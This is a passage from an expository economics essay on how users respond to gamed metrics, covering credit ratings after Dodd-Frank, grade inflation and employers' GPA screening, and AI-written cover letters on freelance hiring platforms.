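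This made ratings valuable whether or not they were accurate. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at the rating agency Moody's, warned that companies would end up paying for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. The insurer AIG sold banks $379 billion of protection that, by its own account, was for "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". In 2002 regulators reduced the capital that banks needed for highly rated commercial mortgage securities. Soroushian also cites research that found agencies then upgraded those securities much faster than comparable residential ones, for which the rules had not changed.

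From July 2007 the rating agencies downgraded mortgage securities on an unprecedented scale, some from high grades to junk within a short time, which made the problem with their ratings obvious. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and find alternatives. This was close to an experiment on what users do when the law no longer requires them to use a discredited metric.

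Regulators found ratings hard to replace. They often defined a creditworthy security and left banks to show that their holdings qualified, although banks have an incentive to overstate the quality of what they own. International rules had sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk, but the new American rules had only one, so a bank gained nothing from holding safer bonds. For government debt, regulators turned to country classifications from the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, which warns that they do not measure the same risk as credit ratings. The work was also slow. The SEC was still removing ratings from its rules 13 years after the act, when Lizarraga (2023), then a commissioner, welcomed one such decision.

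Private use of ratings grew in the meantime. Baghai and colleagues searched bond fund prospectuses and found that the share of American funds whose mandates refer to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. The European share rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. Funds also mostly kept to these mandates. Among funds restricted to investment-grade bonds, which are safer, 96% of the corporate bonds held had investment-grade ratings. Mollengarden argues in a note for a Yale law review that removing references to ratings from regulations did not match the problem Congress had identified, which was investors' excessive reliance on ratings.

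Baghai and colleagues offer three compatible explanations. Investors may still have trusted ratings of ordinary bonds, because the worst losses came from complex mortgage securities that most of these funds do not hold. Competition may have pushed managers to reassure clients by accepting stricter limits on risk. Or ratings may be a convention that persists because everyone else uses them, even if something better exists. Younger funds were more likely to use ratings than older ones, so old documents that nobody updated cannot fully explain why ratings stayed in use. This finding is equally consistent with continued trust in ratings and with a convention that new funds also have to follow.

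The law did change some behavior. *The Game Changer* reports that companies issuing bonds near the investment-grade boundary became less likely to seek a third rating, which suggests that some of the earlier demand for third ratings came from regulation.

Ratings themselves may also have improved where users had become less dependent on them. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam examined how bond prices reacted to 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014. A downgrade should lower a bond's price if it gives investors new information. After the act, downgrades moved the prices of simple bonds more than they had before the crisis, but the effect did not change significantly for bonds from companies that are harder to analyze. The improvement came mainly from bonds that insurers and mutual funds held little of.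 Those investors still used ratings to set capital charges or define mandates, so agencies could count on their demand. Other studies differ on whether ratings became more informative after the act. But if Jankowitsch and colleagues are right, tying users to a metric also weakens the incentive to make it accurate.

### Telling rational discounting from inertia

Continued use of a gamed metric may not be a failure, because a weakened signal still carries information. In the model where discounting a metric works better than abandoning it, users without a better signal should keep giving it some weight. But observers cannot tell from continued use alone whether users have adjusted sensibly for the gaming.

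One way to distinguish people who use a gamed metric out of habit from those who carefully adjust for its flaws is to see whether they switch when a better metric is just as easy to get. Scientists who kept using the standard h-index when a more accurate version was available seem more like the first group, although anyone who switched would have had to explain the unfamiliar number to colleagues.

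Some users drop a metric only where it has failed, as American state insurance regulators did with credit ratings. In 2009, before the Dodd-Frank Act, their national association hired the investment company PIMCO to model losses on residential mortgage securities, and a year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. The results replaced ratings in setting insurers' capital requirements for these securities. The association kept using ratings for other bonds, where they had a better record. Bond funds' continued use of ratings for ordinary bonds may be sensible for the same reason.

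Rational users should change how much weight they give a metric when it becomes more or less informative. Those with the most chance to learn should adjust most, as experienced employers did with cover letters once applicants could have AI write them. Users who kept a metric out of inertia would not change its weight.

The most direct way to check whether users trust a metric too much is to compare people they treated alike despite different scores. Suppose a firm pays two groups of recruits the same wage, one because of high test scores and the other because of strong references. If the firm weighs both kinds of evidence correctly, the groups should perform equally well on average. If the high scorers do worse, the firm still trusts the test too much.

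The labor platform had the data for such a comparison. Filippas and colleagues measured how informative the ratings were, but not whether employers gave them the right weight. The private feedback from before March 2015, when employers had little reason to inflate it, could serve as the audit measure. If freelancers with higher public ratings received worse private feedback than others hired for similar work at the same wage, employers were relying too much on the public ratings.

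## Employers and inflated grades

No law or contract requires American employers to screen graduates by grades, and a firm that hires the wrong graduate bears the loss itself. If gamed metrics correct themselves anywhere, they should do so here. Employers did rely less on grades after 2018, but there is little evidence that grade inflation was the reason, and grades kept rising afterward.

### How much grades have risen

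*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) reports that average college grades in the United States have risen by 0.35 points on a 4-point scale since the mid-1980s. Evidence for earlier decades is mixed. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) analyzed four nationally representative samples and found that in the decades after 1972, grades rose at high schools but fell at four-year colleges.

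The rise at Harvard is much steeper. A's made up 24% of undergraduate letter grades there in 2005 and 60% in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. The median grade-point average (GPA) at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years, according to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The top half of a graduating class now falls within a range of 0.17 points, down from 0.44. Employers can still use GPA to identify weak Harvard students, but they have trouble telling good students from outstanding ones.

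Better students could explain some of the increase in grades. Denning and colleagues checked this in Los Angeles high schools, where students took standardized tests every year. Between 2004 and 2013, the GPA of students with average test scores rose by 0.23 points, so teachers were giving higher grades for the same measured performance.

### Why teachers and colleges give high grades

A professor who grades strictly bears the consequences alone. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) points out that many colleges use student evaluations in tenure and promotion decisions, so annoying students is risky. Students also seek out courses with plenty of A's. Stephanie Burt, an English professor at Harvard, told Harvard Magazine that these pressures fall hardest on faculty without tenure. One professor's strictness does little for employers, because in a degree of 32 courses,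 one B+ in place of an A lowers a student's average by about 0.02 points.

Colleges could overrule their professors, but Chan and colleagues show why a college may inflate grades even when employers expect it to. Employers in their model know each graduate's grade and how many A's the college gave. They don't know how many strong students the college had that year, so a large number of A's could mean many strong students or generous grading.

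Suppose a college has 100 graduates a year. In one year out of five, 60 of them are strong, and in ordinary years 30 are. Employers pay $70,000 to a graduate they know is strong and $40,000 to one they know is weak. The college wants all its graduates to earn well, but it cares twice as much about the pay of the strong ones, who may become its most generous donors. It can give either 30 or 60 A's.

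If the college gives 30 A's, employers know that every A is deserved and pay $70,000 for each. If employers trusted the college completely, they would also pay $70,000 for each A when it gave 60, so it would give 60 every year. If they expected 60 every year, they would pay only $58,000 for each A, and the college would do better to grade honestly in ordinary years.

The stable outcome lies in between, with the college inflating grades in half of its ordinary years. When employers see 60 A's, on average two-thirds of them are deserved, so they pay $60,000. Inflating grades in an ordinary year then costs 30 strong graduates $10,000 each and earns 30 weak graduates an extra $20,000 each. Because the college counts the strong graduates' loss double, the loss and the gain both come to $600,000, and it has no reason to inflate more or less often.

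In general, the probability of inflating in an ordinary year is

p = π/(1 − π) × F/U × 1/(R − 1)

Here π is the chance of a strong year, F and U are the shares of strong students in strong and ordinary years, and R is the weight the college puts on strong graduates' pay. In the example, the formula gives 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. If the formula gives more than 1, the college always inflates grades.

Employers lose nothing in this outcome, because on average they pay A graduates what those graduates are worth. The college loses because, in its strong years, 60 strong graduates earn $60,000 instead of $70,000. It would be better off if it could commit to honest grading. Employers would share the loss if they also had to match graduates to jobs, and Chan and colleagues expect inflated grades to reduce total output in that case.

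Inflation can also spread between colleges. If student quality rises and falls together at many colleges, many A's at one make many A's at another easier to believe. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, also find that inflation is contagious, because each university ignores the damage its easy grades do to the value of good grades in general. However, a VoxEU article describes a model in which the freedom to inflate grades gives schools more reason to invest in teaching, which can leave employers better off than perfectly informative grades would.

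### What the NACE surveys show

Each fall, NACE asks employers about their plans to hire from the next graduating class. The table combines NACE's figures on screening by GPA with the share of employers that planned to hire more graduates than the year before. Asterisks mark years when the count includes only employers that answered the question about hiring plans.

| Graduating class | Employers surveyed | Screen by GPA | Plan to hire more |
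|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 172* | 73% | 39% |
| 2020 | 150* | 63% | 46% |
| 2021 | 227* | 57% | 17% |
| 2022 | 157 | 46% | 60% |
| 2023 | 246 | 37% | 51% |
| 2024 | 241* | 38% | 28% |
| 2025 | 237 | 46% | 27% |
| 2026 | 183 | 42% | – |

NACE published two conflicting figures for 2025. *Nearly Two-Thirds of Employers Use Skills-based Hiring Practices for New Entry-level Hires* (Gatta, 2024) reported 46%, based on the survey of 237 employers in August and September 2024. A slide in NACE's *Job Outlook 2025 Spring Update* (2025), with a headline about a third straight year below 40%, gives 38.1%, based on a separate survey of 216 employers in February and March 2025.

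The slide compares the spring figure for 2025 with fall figures for 2023 and 2024. In the fall figures alone, the share was below 40% for only two years. The data show no sign that employers regularly rely less on grades in spring than in fall. In 2022, NACE's spring figure was 43.5%, about three points lower than the fall one, but in 2023 it was 39%, two points higher than the fall one (*Job Outlook 2023 Spring Update*, 2023).

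Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and NACE's samples are not random, since only about a fifth of eligible members respond. Sampling error could easily explain the rebound from 37% to 42%, but the drop from 73% to 42% is far too large for that. Starting from 2019 also makes the decline look larger, because that year was a peak, up from 67.5% two years earlier.

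About two in five employers still screen by grades, so employers as a whole give grades less weight but have not abandoned them. Employers that drop a grade cut-off may also look at grades later in the process. NACE's *Internship Experience Often the Deciding Factor Between Equal Candidates* (2026) still lists a GPA of at least 3.0 among the attributes that can decide between two equal candidates, though it ranks below leadership positions and general work experience.

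Even employers that kept the same grade cut-off came to rely on grades less, because more graduates clear a fixed cut-off as grades rise. The most common cut-off was 3.0 in both 2019 and 2021. At Harvard, where the median is 3.83, that can exclude very few graduates. An employer trying to correct for inflation would have raised the cut-off.

### Why employers stopped screening by grades

NACE's explanations for the decline don't mention grade inflation. College Recruiter (2021) quoted NACE as saying employers were "almost certainly" dropping cut-offs to diversify their workforces. In fall 2021, NACE added that competition for talent had led employers to rethink how they screen, and that cut-offs put students who work their way through college at a disadvantage. Gray (2022) gave the same two reasons when the share reached 37%. NACE also said many people doubted whether GPA shows who can do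 a job, but they could have doubted this even if grades had never risen. These explanations are NACE's interpretation of the trend, so they are weak evidence too.

Timing offers a better test. Grades had been rising for decades, yet screening by GPA increased until 2019 and then halved in four years. A slow loss of information could still lead to a sudden drop in screening if many employers stopped finding GPA useful at the same time, and grades did jump during the pandemic. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 41% in 2019–20 to 54% a year later. But screening had already fallen by ten points before the pandemic began, and it stopped falling after 2023, while the share of A's in those courses rose from 55% to 66%.

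A tight labor market explains some of the pattern. Employers that struggle to fill jobs can't be as selective, and screening reached its low after two years in which most employers planned to hire more graduates. Screening was higher again in 2025, when few employers planned to expand and they rated the job market for graduates worse than the year before, according to NACE's *Job Outlook 2025* (2024). But screening also fell for the class of 2021, when 31% of employers planned to cut hiring, and it peaked in the strong labor market of 2018.

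The trend toward skills-based hiring, or judging applicants by the abilities a job requires, is also an incomplete explanation. NACE first asked about it in fall 2024, two years after screening by GPA had reached its low. Employers also combine the two practices. In NACE's 2026 survey, 67% of employers that screen by GPA also consider whether candidates have shown proficiency in key competencies, compared with 73% of those that don't screen by GPA.

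Some employers are returning to grades for reasons that mirror the ones NACE gave for leaving them. Angelo (2026), in *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring*, cites the expense of recruiting widely, weaker commitment to diversity programs, and applications that look identical because candidates used AI to write them. None of these reasons required grades to become more accurate. A grade can deserve more weight when other signals get worse, even if it is no more informative than before.

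The surveys show how many employers screen by grades, but not why. NACE questions a different mix of firms each year, and a yes-or-no answer about screening doesn't show how much weight employers give grades. To isolate the effect of grade inflation, researchers would have to follow the same employers over time and see whether they dropped cut-offs mainly for graduates of colleges or departments that grade leniently.

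One result hints at such a pattern. In fall 2021, every utility company in the survey still screened by GPA. Utilities hire many engineers, and Chan and colleagues expect less inflation in engineering because exams there reveal mediocre students more easily. But NACE's samples include very few utilities, with only seven in spring 2025. Inflation may have made it easier for employers to drop GPA screening once they had other reasons to, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

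### What employers use instead

Employers that don't screen by GPA look at much the same things as those that do. In NACE's 2026 survey, as reported in the University of Oregon's *2026 Job Market Trends Every Student Should Know*, academic major matters to 94% of employers that don't screen by GPA and 96% of those that do. Industry experience matters to 81% and 82% respectively, and internships in the industry to 79% and 87%. Many employers therefore seem to have stopped using grades without adding another criterion.

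A student's major shows what they studied, and perhaps what interests them, but not how well they learned it. Most students can choose a marketable major, unless their college restricts entry to it. They can then take the easiest courses the major allows, and an employer without a GPA cut-off is less likely to notice how they did.

Internships are much more informative, at least to the firm that provides them. A manager who has supervised a student for a summer has seen their work, which is hard to fake for that long. Other employers see only a line on a résumé, which the student can exaggerate. Drexel LeBow's *Early Career Skills Outlook* (2026), which surveyed 647 mostly small and mid-sized employers, found that internships and similar placements were the main setting for judging candidates.

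Internship places are limited, and students who need to earn money or cannot move to another city may be unable to take one. Employers wanted to help some of these same students by dropping GPA cut-offs. Some employers try to allow for students' lack of internships. In NACE's spring 2025 survey, 47% of those that didn't screen by GPA gave credit for part-time jobs that helped to pay for college. Employers are also demanding more experience for entry-level jobs, which Zillman (2026) calls "experience creep" in *How AI and ‘experience creep’ are making it harder for new graduates*. If everyone needs an internship to get a first job, students will compete for internships as they once did for grades.

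Skills tests measure performance on a sample of tasks, and any applicant can take one if the employer offers it. NACE's *Skills-Based Hiring Grows, but College Students Don’t Fully Understand It* (2026) reports that nearly half of graduating seniors said an employer had asked them to demonstrate their skills in an assessment. Applicants can share questions, pay for coaching or get help from AI. NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) reports that only 20% of employers had tools to detect AI assistance in applications, tests or interviews.

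Of the employers that practice skills-based hiring, 87% use it in interviews, more than at any other stage. Interviews allow follow-up questions, but they take too long to replace a cut-off that reduces hundreds of applications to a short list. They also reward preparation. The University of Oregon advises club treasurers to describe the role as budget management experience, and suggests replacing "Took Marketing 301" with "Developed data analysis skills". Such advice may help capable students make their abilities clear, but it helps less capable students just as much.

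Some employers rely on the name of the college instead. Angelo reports a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies in which 26% recruited only from a short list of schools, up from 17% in 2022. Employers can check a college's name for free, and it mostly shows that a student did well enough in high school to be admitted. Students can do little to game this signal after enrolling, but its use gives families more reason to compete over admission.

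### Grades and learning after employers left

Grading did not become more honest as fewer employers screened by GPA. While the share of employers who did so fell from 73% to 42%, the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 44% to 66%. One college is weak evidence about the country, but if employers' trust in grades mattered to the people who award them, losing that trust should have corrected grading most at Harvard.

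Chan and colleagues' model may explain why the pressure is so weak. If half of all employers stopped looking at grades and paid every graduate of a college the same, an undeserved A would raise a weak graduate's pay only half as much on average. But a devalued A would also cost a strong graduate only half as much. The two effects would still balance at the same point, so the college would inflate grades as often as before.

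Grade inflation can even get worse when employers stop reading transcripts. It then does less harm to strong graduates' pay, but professors who give easy grades also still get better evaluations and fuller classes. A drawback that doesn't depend on employers, such as embarrassment in the press, would discourage inflation. But employers that no longer read transcripts have little reason to complain about them, and they never paid the professors.

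Lenient grading can also reduce what students learn. Denning and colleagues used records from Los Angeles and Maryland high schools to identify teachers who gave higher grades than their students' test scores and past performance would predict. They compared the students' later results, controlling for each teacher's effect on test scores and behavior. In Los Angeles, a year with teachers one standard deviation more lenient than average lowered the next year's test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. In Maryland, such a year lowered earnings by between $56 and $145 a year over the first six years after students were due to graduate.

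These effects are small for one student, but a teacher has about 90 students a year. Denning and colleagues estimate that one such teacher reduces their students' combined lifetime earnings by about $214,000 for each year of teaching. By contrast, teachers who were reluctant to fail students at the pass mark had fewer who repeated a year and more who graduated, with little effect on long-run earnings.

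The likely explanation is that students study less when a good grade takes less work. Denning and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in colleges. If it does, employers cannot undo the damage by ignoring grades. They may add to it unless they replace grades with something that rewards the same learning, because students have less reason to work for a grade that no employer looks at.

### Grade caps and admissions tests

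In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four, starting in fall 2027. A course with 150 students could give 34 A's. Supporters expect the cap to reduce A's to about a third of all grades. The faculty also voted to award internal honors by students' average percentile rank, which will not appear on transcripts.

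Employers did come up in the debate. Burt, who voted for the cap, said inflation had made Harvard grades "almost unintelligible" to many of them, and the dean of undergraduate education, Amanda Claybaugh, argued that grades should show employers where students excel. The loss of information was therefore one reason for reform, which gives the optimists some support. But Stuart Shieber, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, called inflation a collective-action problem that no professor could fix alone. Solving it took a binding vote, whereas the optimists' argument relies on people acting separately.

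Pressure from the administration may have lowered grades even before the vote. The share of A's fell by nearly seven percentage points in the fall semester of 2025, according to ovr.news' summary of student newspaper reporting, *Harvard Faculty Approve Grade Cap* (2026). Claybaugh had published a report calling for reform that October. She has since urged professors to observe the cap a year early.

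Employers will learn more from the cap about the best students than about the rest, because it doesn't limit A-minuses. In the extreme case where every student who missed an A got an A-minus, Harvard's grades would separate out the top third of students instead of the bottom third. That would help a firm that wants only outstanding graduates, but not one with a GPA cut-off of 3.0, since an A-minus counts as about 3.7.

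Students and professors can also adapt to the cap. A professor can give six A's in a seminar of ten, so students who want an A may do better in small courses. Professors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Others are changing what they grade. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) describes how Peter Simpson, an acting teacher, is giving more weight to writing assignments, attendance and punctuality because grades based on them are easier to justify to students. He worries about having to give the best performer in a class a B while a less creative student meets every requirement.

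The Harvard Crimson's editorial board objects in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that the cap confuses a common standard with a common distribution. It points to advanced courses such as Mathematics 55, where nearly all the students are exceptional. Capping A's there would hide their quality from an employer who doesn't know the course.

Other colleges may follow. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Yale had a proposal to cap A's too. Fortune (2026) reports that President Donald Trump wants to tie universities' federal funding to their grading standards.

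Selective colleges acted faster when they were the ones relying on grades. During the pandemic, many stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the main American admissions tests, which left them more dependent on high-school grades. MIT reinstated its requirement in 2022, and Dartmouth and Harvard did so in 2024. MIT and Dartmouth said that scores helped them predict how applicants would cope with their courses. A college that admits unprepared students sees them struggle within months and has to teach them for years, so it has a strong reason to find a better signal. All three colleges kept using high-school grades alongside the test scores, which high-school teachers cannot inflate, although families can pay for coaching to raise them.

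## Cover letters after AI writing tools

Grades lost information slowly, and employers had other reasons to stop screening by them. Cover letters offer a more direct test of how users respond when a signal becomes easy to fake. In 2022 and 2023, AI writing tools made it easy to tailor a letter to any job. Records from an online marketplace show that employers soon gave letters less weight and looked more at workers' track records. It is much less clear that track records helped them choose workers as good as before.

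### The AI Bid Writer

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs such as building a website. Workers reply with a price and a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks the applicants by a reputation score that reflects the number and strength of their past reviews. The employer can then chat privately with some of them, which counts as a callback, and offer one the job.

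On April 19, 2023, the platform launched the AI Bid Writer without warning. The tool wrote a proposal for a particular job with one click. Only workers who paid for a membership of at least $8.95 a month could use it. Employers could not see who had access or which proposals came from the tool.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, submitted from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured tailoring by how much a proposal's words overlapped with the job post's, giving more weight to unusual words. For one post requesting a horizontally scrolling section on a website, an AI-written proposal that repeated the request in detail scored 0.54 out of 1. A proposal that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.34 because it named the task, while a polite letter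 that could have gone to any employer scored 0.001.

The measure does not account for style, but it reflected something employers cared about. Before the launch, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored was 17% more likely to win the job.

Cui and colleagues measured the tool's effect on proposals by comparing workers with and without access, before and after the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, so they had to assume that GPT-4's effect had already settled. Access to the tool increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it increased tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had previously sent the most generic proposals gained the most. After the launch, the tool wrote about 17% of all proposals, and workers submitted more than three-quarters of these within a minute.

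Workers with access may also have received about 5% more callbacks, but this estimate is fragile. A large gain would be surprising if employers were already discounting tailored proposals.

### How employers responded

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks became 51.8% weaker after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change appeared within a month and lasted to the end of the data. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for AI-written proposals and by 36% for proposals from workers who did not use the tool. A worker who still read each job post and wrote a careful reply therefore lost much of the benefit of doing so.

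Employers gave tailoring less weight than before. Cui and colleagues compared proposals at each level of tailoring and found that the advantage over the least tailored proposals had shrunk at every level. This rules out the simpler explanation that employers kept the same standards, but so many proposals now met them that further tailoring made no difference.

This part of the study compares the market before and after the launch, without a control group of unaffected employers, so GPT-4 may have contributed to the decline. But ChatGPT was already available during the "before" months, so employers may have begun discounting proposals earlier, and the full decline since 2022 could be larger.

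Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch reacted more strongly. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% for them and by 28.5% for the others. These experienced employers had relied more on tailoring to begin with, and the two groups ended up giving it about the same weight.

Few of these employers could have learned from disappointing recruits, because most hire for a single project. More likely, they noticed an unusual number of polished proposals or heard about ChatGPT. People who use a metric can therefore detect gaming without seeing how their decisions turn out, at least when the cause is sudden and well known. Slow changes, such as grade inflation, are harder to notice.

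As tailoring lost influence, the link between reputation scores and callbacks became 22% stronger. Neither the link between reputation and job offers nor employers' sensitivity to price changed significantly. Cui and colleagues also found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. They interpret this as employers partly making up for the loss by using work histories, but they call the result preliminary.

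### What proposals used to reveal

The weakening link with callbacks measures employers' reliance on proposals. To study whether the proposals had also become less informative, Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the same platform between 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. Evidence of customization counted double unless the worker had copied nearly all the text from another proposal.

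Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Workers spent an average of only 88 seconds reading the job post and writing a proposal, but those who took longer wrote better proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. This fits Spence's account, in which a signal is informative because capable people can send it with less effort.

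By the spring of 2024, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth only as much as a $15 lower bid. The same improvement in reputation was worth $46, up from $28. Better proposals no longer predicted five-star work, although reputation still did. Among proposals the platform's tool wrote, those that took longer tended to get lower grades.

Proposals' grades varied more after ChatGPT than before, but the differences no longer helped employers predict who would do good work. Employers who still favored better proposals may therefore have been giving them too much weight. However, the later data on completed work cover only 1,659 hired workers, too few to be sure.

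### Why a quick switch can still lead to worse choices

To estimate how much losing proposals affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They estimate a correlation of 0.55 between the quality of proposals and workers' ability, so proposals explain about 30% of the variation in ability. The other traits in the model (reputation, country and how soon a worker applied) explain only about 3%.

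Suppose an employer considers 12 workers asking the same price and picks the one with the best proposal. If ability and proposal quality follow a normal distribution, that worker's ability will be 0.9 standard deviations above average. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers value one standard deviation of ability at $52, so this choice is worth about $47 more than picking someone at random. An employer who chooses by the other traits gets a worker only 0.28 standard deviations above average, a gain of about $15. Once proposals no longer indicate ability, the employer is right to switch to the other traits immediately, but still ends up $32 worse off than before.

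In the full model, workers also compete on price. When Galdin and Silbert simulate a market without informative proposals, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More capable workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because their time is worth more elsewhere, so they struggle to win jobs by underbidding.

The 3% figure may understate how much a track record reveals, because the model infers ability from workers' prices and the effort they put into proposals, not from the quality of their finished work. A rough calculation from the pre-ChatGPT estimates suggests that, among hired workers, a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation raised the chance of five-star work by about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 points for the same increase in proposal quality. This comparison probably favors reputation, since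 employers on such platforms often inflate their ratings, and those ratings also feed into reputation scores.

The simulation seems to conflict with the finding that hiring and wages did not change. The results differ partly because Cui and colleagues observed a partial loss of information over five months, while Galdin and Silbert simulate a total loss after everyone has adjusted. In the real market, employers could also learn about applicants from private chats.

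The two studies also measure different things. The number of jobs filled does not show who filled them. Even with no informative proposals, the simulated hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and average wages by 5%. A partial loss of information should cause smaller changes, which would be hard to see in a few months of data. Employers could have been hiring weaker workers throughout without a visible drop in the number of jobs filled.

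The simulation also raises a problem for the optimists' argument, which relies on a bad signal harming its users. Employers get weaker workers but pay them less, for a net gain of less than 1%. Workers as a group lose 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. If this is right, employers as a group have little financial reason to look for a better signal. Capable workers have the strongest reason, but they cannot decide what employers look at.

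### The cost to newcomers

Before ChatGPT, a new worker with no reviews on the platform could partly make up for this by writing a good proposal. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that a proposal 1.1 standard deviations better than average offset a reputation one standard deviation below average. By 2024, the proposal had to be 3.1 standard deviations better than average, which hardly anyone could achieve.

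Workers can instead ask for less money. To offset the same gap in reputation, a worker had to bid $28 less before ChatGPT and $46 less in 2024, or about a third of the average bid. Newcomers who can afford this may accept it to get their first reviews, but others may never get the chance to show what they can do.

Newcomers also faced more competition from one another. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 21%, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Cui and colleagues say the shift to reputation may have put newcomers at a disadvantage, but they did not measure this.

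Employers may lose from this too. An employer who tries out an unknown worker bears the whole risk, but the resulting review helps every later employer. Each employer therefore has too little reason to hire a newcomer, and relying more on reputation makes this worse. Employers as a group discover fewer good workers, even though each one chooses sensibly given the information available.

Outside such platforms, many applicants are like newcomers. School leavers and new graduates rarely have a public record of paid work, so employers who stop trusting their letters cannot check reviews instead. A portfolio of early work is a poor substitute if AI can produce it. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models this problem for young workers, whose first projects normally build their skills as well as demonstrate them.

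### Experiments with recruiters

Marketplace data cannot show exactly what each applicant would have written without AI. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues directly compared writing with and without access to AI in an experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities. The students wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and a randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four firms graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

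Letters from the ChatGPT group were 0.22 standard deviations better on average, and the gain was largest among the weakest letters. However, the recruiters were not significantly more likely to want to interview these students. ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the grammatical errors but made the text harder to read.

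AI had therefore improved the parts of the letter that mattered least to recruiters. This may no longer be true, because the students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The experiment also had so few students that it could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters to evaluate some of the letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at telling whether a student had used ChatGPT. When they were told which letters had AI help, they became more willing to interview students who had written excellent letters without it. Reliable labels could therefore restore some of the lost information, but applicants who use AI would have little reason to disclose it. Using a model based on both experiments, the researchers estimate that AI use makes matching workers to jobs up to 0.8% less efficient.

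Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested more directly whether AI makes it harder to recognize expertise. They had 343 people write job applications or business pitches in a field they had experience in and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience, who knew which texts had been written with ChatGPT, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

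The evaluators gave higher grades to the texts written with ChatGPT, but they did not judge the writers more likely to be experts. With or without ChatGPT, they put the chance that a writer was an expert at about 45% on average, when the true share was half. In effect, they subtracted the average improvement, but they could not correct for differences in how much ChatGPT had helped each writer. Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure.

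That increase is modest, and it depends on how one counts errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.304 without AI to 0.308 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In both cases, evaluators would have done better by ignoring the texts and giving every writer a 50% chance of being an expert, which would have produced an error of 0.25. They could recognize experts slightly better than chance, so giving the texts a little weight would have reduced the error further, but they were much too confident in their judgments.

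Evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when the writers used ChatGPT. The tool helped experts in this group more than non-experts, perhaps because experts knew the English terms of their field and could guide it better. For example, if an expert's letter goes from 60 points to 80 and a non-expert's from 60 to 65, evaluators can tell the two apart only after both have used AI. Exam preparation may have had a similar effect in Brazil.

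Across all writers, ChatGPT appeared to help non-experts slightly more than experts, although the evidence is weak. The evaluators seem to have sensed that texts written with ChatGPT were less reliable. They were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check, when a writer had used it.

### What a better substitute would cost

In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers use live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Such trials are harder to fake than a letter, but they cost more.

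For jobs posted after ChatGPT's release, the average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's data was $108. Trying out three workers for 10% of the job each would cost about $32, or $22 more than paying only the worker who gets the job. If the three were chosen at random and asked for the same price, the trial results would need a correlation of about 0.5 with ability to justify the extra $22. Proposals had nearly that correlation before ChatGPT. This estimate leaves out the time the employer would spend explaining the job three times and comparing the results. Trials make more sense for larger jobs, where a bad choice costs more.

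Employers may also come to care less about finding the best worker. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) analyzed 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, another large marketplace, up to March 2026. After the release of ChatGPT, workers' profiles, credentials and reputation together became about 8% less important for demand in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to categories with no exposure. Price became about 1% more important. Both effects were still growing at the end of the period.

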